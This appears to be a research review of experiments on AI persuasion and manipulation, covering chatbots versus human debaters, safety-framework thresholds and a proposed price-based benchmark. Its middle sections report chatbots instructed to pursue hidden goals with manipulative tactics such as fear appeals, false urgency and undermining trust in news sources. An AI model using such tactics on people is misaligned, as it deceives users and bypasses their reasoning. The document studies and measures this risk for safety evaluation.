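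The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

However, 15 and eight data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any link harder to find. Because the correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, they don't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether she signs.

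The results for the factual instruction are better evidence. In the first experiment, the instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it produced no more signatures. In the second, it was again among the best at changing opinions but came last for signatures. A company that ranks sales chatbots by how much customers say they like a product could therefore choose the wrong chatbot.

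One explanation is that opinions and actions changed in different people. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, but mostly won signatures from people who already did. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. Similarly, the financial-aid reminders did little for the students who were least likely to apply.

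*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change donations.

### Human experts as the comparison

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with several groups of people in text chats about British policies. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them:

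| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Many later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which is not statistically significant, and the AI remained more persuasive.

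The AI's lead seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore tested a slower AI with human-length messages. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If the target average is $\bar E$ words, and the model has averaged $\bar M_t$ words over the share $p_t$ of the sample collected so far, the next request is

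$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\bar M_t}{1-p_t}.$$

If the target is 51 words and the average is 60 halfway through, the AI is next asked for 42 words. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This supports the suspicion that a conversation beats a 200-word message partly because it contains more information. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and groups that made more claims, human or AI, also changed opinions more. But the limits changed both length and speed, so it's unclear which mattered. The rules may also have held back the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as customer service workers can. No shop would slow its chatbot down, so the AI without limits is the right comparison for a company that wants to know what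 a chatbot would achieve.

In the last experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked participants to donate to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p (21.3% of the bonus), and the canvassers raised it by about 7p (6.6%).

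The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The 14.7-point difference is well established (11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Across that range, a 14.7-point difference would make the AI about 2 to 11 times as effective. These canvassers may also do better face to face than in a text chat.

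The effects faded over time. Among people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Fading matters less to a shop whose customers buy straight after the chat than to a campaign that talks to voters months before an election.

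### Manipulation, persuasion and one-sided cards

None of these results shows whether the AI persuaded people fairly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Because manipulation wrongs the person even if it fails, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both how often a model tries to manipulate (propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

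One study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. Another group's chatbot had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. The control group flipped over cards that gave arguments for only one side.

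Because the cards were as one-sided as the chatbots, the experiment measures what a conversation adds to a static message. With no information as the control, the effects would probably have looked larger. The table shows, first, how many of the people who initially disagreed with the goal changed sides, and then how many of all participants committed money:

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
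|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus for a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: staked an extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That ranking depends partly on the cards the AI was compared with. The chatbot told to manipulate changed more minds about supplements (55%) than about policies (49%), but the supplement cards were much more persuasive than the policy cards, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, so the AI itself was probably weaker in health too.

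The effects on money were smaller, and only those in finance were statistically significant. In finance, participants staked the bonus on their own final portfolio, whichever fund it favoured, so the chatbot may have made them more confident investors without steering their money towards the fund it promoted. The bonuses were a few dollars at most. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, though participants learned this only afterwards.

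Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one market may not predict results in another well.

### Why manipulative tactics did not predict success

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own judgment. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the one told not to deceive. But the share of people who changed sides was nearly the same for both chatbots, at 49% and 46%.

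The simplest explanation is that ordinary one-sided argument produced most of the persuasion and manipulation added little. That may not hold for every subject. On supplements, 55% of participants changed sides with the chatbot told to manipulate, compared with 41% with the other chatbot. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulative tactics caused the gap on supplements.

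Different cues may also have offset each other. People were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But the chatbot chose its tactics during the conversation. It may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make these tactics look counterproductive even if they helped a little. Testing this would require assigning individual tactics at random.

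The count of cues is also imprecise. The model that searched for them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. These errors make any link between manipulation and success harder to measure. They have much less effect on the comparison between the two chatbots, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and recorded people's choices directly.

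## What a benchmark against prices and generic messages would need

Researchers have compared frontier models with one-sided cards, written messages, campaign videos and human experts, but not with a discount. We therefore don't know whether a model that changes 10 choices in 100 does as much as a 5% price cut or a 50% one. The companies that build these models don't require that comparison in their safety rules.

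### What safety frameworks use as a baseline

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

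A footnote in the framework defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. Read literally, this baseline includes everything a manipulator could already do, such as advertising, hiring canvassers or paying people. The framework doesn't specify which of these a test should use. Google DeepMind (2026) connects the threshold to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, whose control group read one-sided cards. If those cards had been more persuasive, the same model would have looked less dangerous.

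The framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, releasing another model adds little risk. That argument requires a test precise enough to tell two models apart.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The first published version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change and quoted a RAND Europe researcher who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. A comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator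 Risk Identification* (2025) lists manipulation among Google DeepMind's risk categories but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no persuasion threshold. It discusses manipulation only for models that might pursue their own goals, where a developer may need evidence that its models are not inclined to manipulate users. Such evidence concerns propensity, so a model could pass while being extremely persuasive on request. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation and assesses models in tiers.

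The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the code both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), each company that signs the code must set and justify its own clear, measurable thresholds for every systemic risk it identifies. A company could therefore choose a conventional lever, such as a discount, as its baseline, but this measure doesn't require it to.

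### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal. Each participant gets £15 and visits a small online shop with four similar products at £10 each. She can buy one or keep all the money. A computer randomly picks one product to promote and assigns her to one of seven groups:

- no message
- the best generic message
- 50p off the promoted product
- £1 off
- £2 off
- a conversation with a model that promotes the product
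- the same conversation with £1 off

The discount groups see the lower price without a sale tag, because a tag would add a message to the price cut. Participants outside the conversation groups have a neutral chat of similar length, so time spent or fatigue can't explain a difference in results between the groups.

The generic message would be the one that won an earlier test of many candidates, including AI-written ones, and it would be about as informative as a typical conversation. Each model would get the same budget for finding the instructions that work best for it. Google DeepMind's framework similarly calls for testing models with the kinds of additions that real users are likely to make.

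Suppose the results were as follows:

| Group | Share who buy the promoted product |
|---|---|
| No message | 20% |
| 50p off | 22% |
| £1 off | 26% |
| £2 off | 34% |
| Best generic message | 24% |
| Conversation | 30% |
| Conversation and £1 off | 33% |

The conversation's result lies halfway between those of the £1 and £2 discounts. If the response is linear between those two points, its price equivalent is

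$$£1+\frac{30-26}{34-26}\times £1=£1.50.$$

By the same method, the generic message is worth 75p. The model adds 6 percentage points over the generic message, or another 75p. Assuming a straight line from no discount to £2 off would have valued the conversation at £1.43 instead of £1.50 and the message at 57p instead of 75p, so testing intermediate discounts matters most for weaker messages.

With £1 off already in place, the conversation adds 7 points instead of 10.

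These scores measure how strongly a model can steer people, but they don't show whether it steers them into bad choices. To test that, three smaller groups would visit a shop with a fifth listing, identical to one of the others but £1 more expensive at £11, so nobody would have a good reason to choose it, whatever their tastes. One group would see no promotion, one would see a generic message promoting the £11 listing, and one would have the model promote it. If the model raised the share who chose that listing from 3% to 8%, an extra 5% of the group would each have paid £1 more for the same item.

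Researchers could then vary the £1 price difference. A model that gets people to pay £3 extra is more worrying than one that fails once the difference exceeds 20p. The earlier fund experiment also had one option that was worse for each investor, but finding it took some arithmetic. When two listings differ only in price, the worse option is obvious, so the experiment tests whether a model can make people ignore it. Participants who overpaid should get their money back afterwards.

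### How many people it takes

Suppose 29% of people buy the promoted product after talking to one model and 31% after talking to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% two-sided test, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.29\times 0.71+0.31\times 0.69)}{0.02^2}\approx 8{,}200$$

people. In the invented results, the difference is worth about 25p. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 33,000 people per group.

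Measuring one model on the price scale is much easier than ranking two similar ones. With 8,200 people in each group, the 95% interval for the conversation's value of £1.50 would run from about £1.35 to £1.65. With 1,000 per group, it would run from about £1 to £2. That might be enough for a safety team that only wants to know whether a model beats a generic message worth 75p.

The seven main groups would need 8,200 people each, or 57,400 in total. If the conversation adds 3 points less when there is already a discount, a sample of that size would also have an 87% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups for the £11 listing can be smaller, because few people would choose it unprompted. About 1,000 people per group gives an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 3% to 5.5% in the share who choose it.

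The total of 60,400 participants is large but realistic, given that the biggest political persuasion study had nearly 77,000. Giving everyone £2 for taking part and £15 to spend would cost about £1.03 million. Paying everyone £2 but carrying out the choices of only one participant in ten, selected at random, would cost about £211,000, not counting recruitment fees and computing. People might take a one-in-ten chance less seriously, so a pilot should check whether they respond to discounts in the same way.

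Each additional model would need another group of 8,200 participants, at about £29,000 under the cheaper scheme. Models can share the discount and generic groups if researchers test them at the same time on the same kinds of people. Reusing groups from an earlier test would save money, but researchers might not be able to tell whether a better result came from the model or from a change in participants or prices.

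A leaderboard requires larger groups. Ten models make 45 pairs to compare, and keeping the overall chance of a false difference at 5% would take roughly 17,700 people per model. If the models were this close, ranks based on groups of 1,000 would mostly reflect noise.

Researchers can use smaller groups if they ask participants about their tastes before the test. If the answers explain 30% of the variation in choices, 5,700 people per group give the same precision as 8,200 would without them. Researchers should also test many kinds of product, because even a very large test with one water bottle would only show how well models sell that bottle.

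### Whether simulated shoppers could replace people

Testing AI shoppers would be far cheaper than testing people, and researchers could repeat the test for every new model. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop where AI agents choose among eight products. The researchers randomly varied each product's price, position, rating, number of reviews and labels, with 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. This design is close to the factorial experiment with an AI-written pitch that nobody has run on people.

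Their statistical model gives product $j$ an appeal that includes $\beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j)$, so a feature with effect $\beta$ offsets a price increase of

$$e^{\beta/|\beta_{\text{price}}|}-1.$$

Applying this formula to their estimates gives the following price equivalents:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
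| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

A product in the top row could thus cost about twice as much without losing sales when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper, but only 17% more when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. A benchmark that used one of these models as its shopper would measure that model's biases along with the seller's persuasiveness. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top one, so a model update could change the score of the same seller. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much.

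The agents also failed some tests in which one option was clearly better. When seven identical products cost the same and an eighth was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed slightly lower prices only about 9% of the time, and larger discounts reduced the errors. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But a simulated shopper that never makes mistakes would also be a poor substitute for real shoppers, who sometimes choose the worse option.

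Some evidence supports simulation. Allouah and colleagues found that a 1% price increase cut the agents' purchases of a product by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which they describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. However, agents can respond realistically to price without doing so to persuasion.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people directly. They gave 17 models pairs of products and sometimes added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for three of the models:

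| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sales line or offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | 34.3 | −4.0 |

Price equivalents, which divide a model's response to a message by its response to price, correct for oversensitivity only if the model exaggerates both responses equally. The table shows that the exaggeration is uneven. A better rating mattered about half as much as a lower price to people, but two and a half times as much to GPT-5. The sales lines mattered about as much as a lower price to people and half as much to GPT-5, while GPT-4o Mini showed no clear response to them.

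The human figures are rough because they come from only 30 people. Only the effect of the sales lines is statistically significant, and even that effect could be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 20 points. The figures are enough to show that some agents react far more strongly than people, but not to calibrate a simulation.

The agents often treated price as a switch, which is another problem for a price scale. Cherep and colleagues found that even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the price difference had only a modest effect on choices. They suggest that small differences already trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response. Instructions about the customer worked the same way. Agents told that the user was on a tight budget chose the cheaper product and largely ignored everything else. A simulated population with different budgets and tastes could therefore consist of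 shoppers who each follow one rigid rule, and its average choices might resemble those of humans even though the individual shoppers don't decide as people do.

Simulation can also distort the persuader's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than with real people. They argue that manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind, which a simulation cannot show.

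I'd use simulated shoppers to find broken pages, weed out weak messages and choose sensible discount levels, but not to produce the final score. To test whether they should be used for more, researchers could use the simulation to predict the human results for, say, 50 messages before running the experiment. It would have to predict each message's price equivalent, because ranking the messages correctly is easier and would not show whether any of them beats a £1 discount.

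The benchmark should test AI buyers separately, because they increasingly shop for people. Allouah and colleagues had one model rewrite a product's description to appeal to another, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer. The effect was significant in only a quarter of the combinations of product category and buyer, but it reached 23.6 points in one. These results measure how a seller's AI affects a buyer's AI, and are weak evidence of how it would affect a person.

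### Reach and cost per person persuaded

The chatbot can't persuade visitors who never talk to it. If only 5% of a real shop's visitors talked to the model, and they responded like the participants, the gain across all visitors would be worth a discount of about 12p, compared with £1.50 among people who talk. The 12p figure is what the shop would gain by adding the chatbot, and measuring it requires another group that can ignore the chat button.

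Price equivalents also ignore the cost of delivering the message. A £1.50 discount that raised the purchase rate to 30% would cost the seller an average of 45p per visitor, because three in ten would claim it. A conversation with the same effect would be better value if it cost less than 45p per visitor, including what the seller spends on getting visitors to talk. That spending could be most of the cost, because the model itself may cost very little.

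Political campaigns face the same problem. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with language models, compared with $100 with traditional methods. Their first experiment randomly assigned 5,150 people to an unrelated video, a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, or conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive, immediately afterwards and five weeks later. In a second experiment on three other issues, they found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human.

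The lower cost per voter is therefore an estimate from simulations, not a result of better arguments. The simulations combine the experimental effects with assumptions about how a campaign would reach people, so the estimate is less certain than the effects themselves. Hedrih also reports that traditional methods currently scale better, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a political chatbot. A campaign that buys its first thousand conversations cheaply could therefore be unable to buy a million more at any price.

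The cost per person persuaded is the average cost of a conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. If a conversation costs $5 and persuades one person in ten, each persuaded voter costs $50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a newer one that persuaded two in ten at the same cost per conversation would halve that figure. But it wouldn't by itself make more voters willing to talk. A benchmark that tests only conversations would measure the improvement in persuasion but not how many voters the model can reach.

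### Objections to a price scale

A belief about immigration, unlike a water bottle, has no market price. A researcher can pay someone to tick a box, sign a petition or repeat a slogan, but not to sincerely change her mind. Offering money for a vote is also illegal in most democracies, and many people would find the offer insulting. If a £5 payment made fewer people support a policy, it would be meaningless to express the effect of a good argument as an equivalent payment.

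Political tests should compare the model with methods that campaigns already use, such as videos, leaflets and conversations with canvassers. The gain over the best generic message and the cost per person persuaded both still work as scores. Donations fall between purchases and politics because a matching offer acts much like a discount. If each donation is matched pound for pound, the charity receives £1 for every 50p the donor gives. Researchers could compare a model's appeal with several matching rates to measure the appeal's effect on something close to a price scale, although a matching offer may also signal that the charity is trustworthy.

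A second objection is that a price scale doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. A model that persuades someone to buy a useful medicine could have the same price equivalent as one that sells her a useless supplement. The £11 listing helps, because anyone who chooses it loses money. But it captures only a small financial loss, not damaged health or a divided family. A failed attempt at manipulation would also have a price equivalent of zero, even though it still wrongs the person.

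Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Experiments can't raise the stakes that high, because no ethics committee should let researchers inflict such harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues accept small losses as a rough indicator, partly because many small harms can add up. But a model's ability to make people waste £1 on a bottle doesn't show whether it could make them waste their savings, so a safety threshold in pounds would be falsely precise.

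Differences in price sensitivity could also mislead a regulator. Suppose a conversation moves 10% of both poor and rich shoppers to the promoted product. If each £1 off moves 12.5% of the poor shoppers but only 5% of the rich ones, the conversation has the same effect as an 80p discount for poor shoppers and a £2 discount for rich ones. Measured in pounds, the model would seem to have less power over poor people, although it swayed the same share of them and losing £1 hurts them more.
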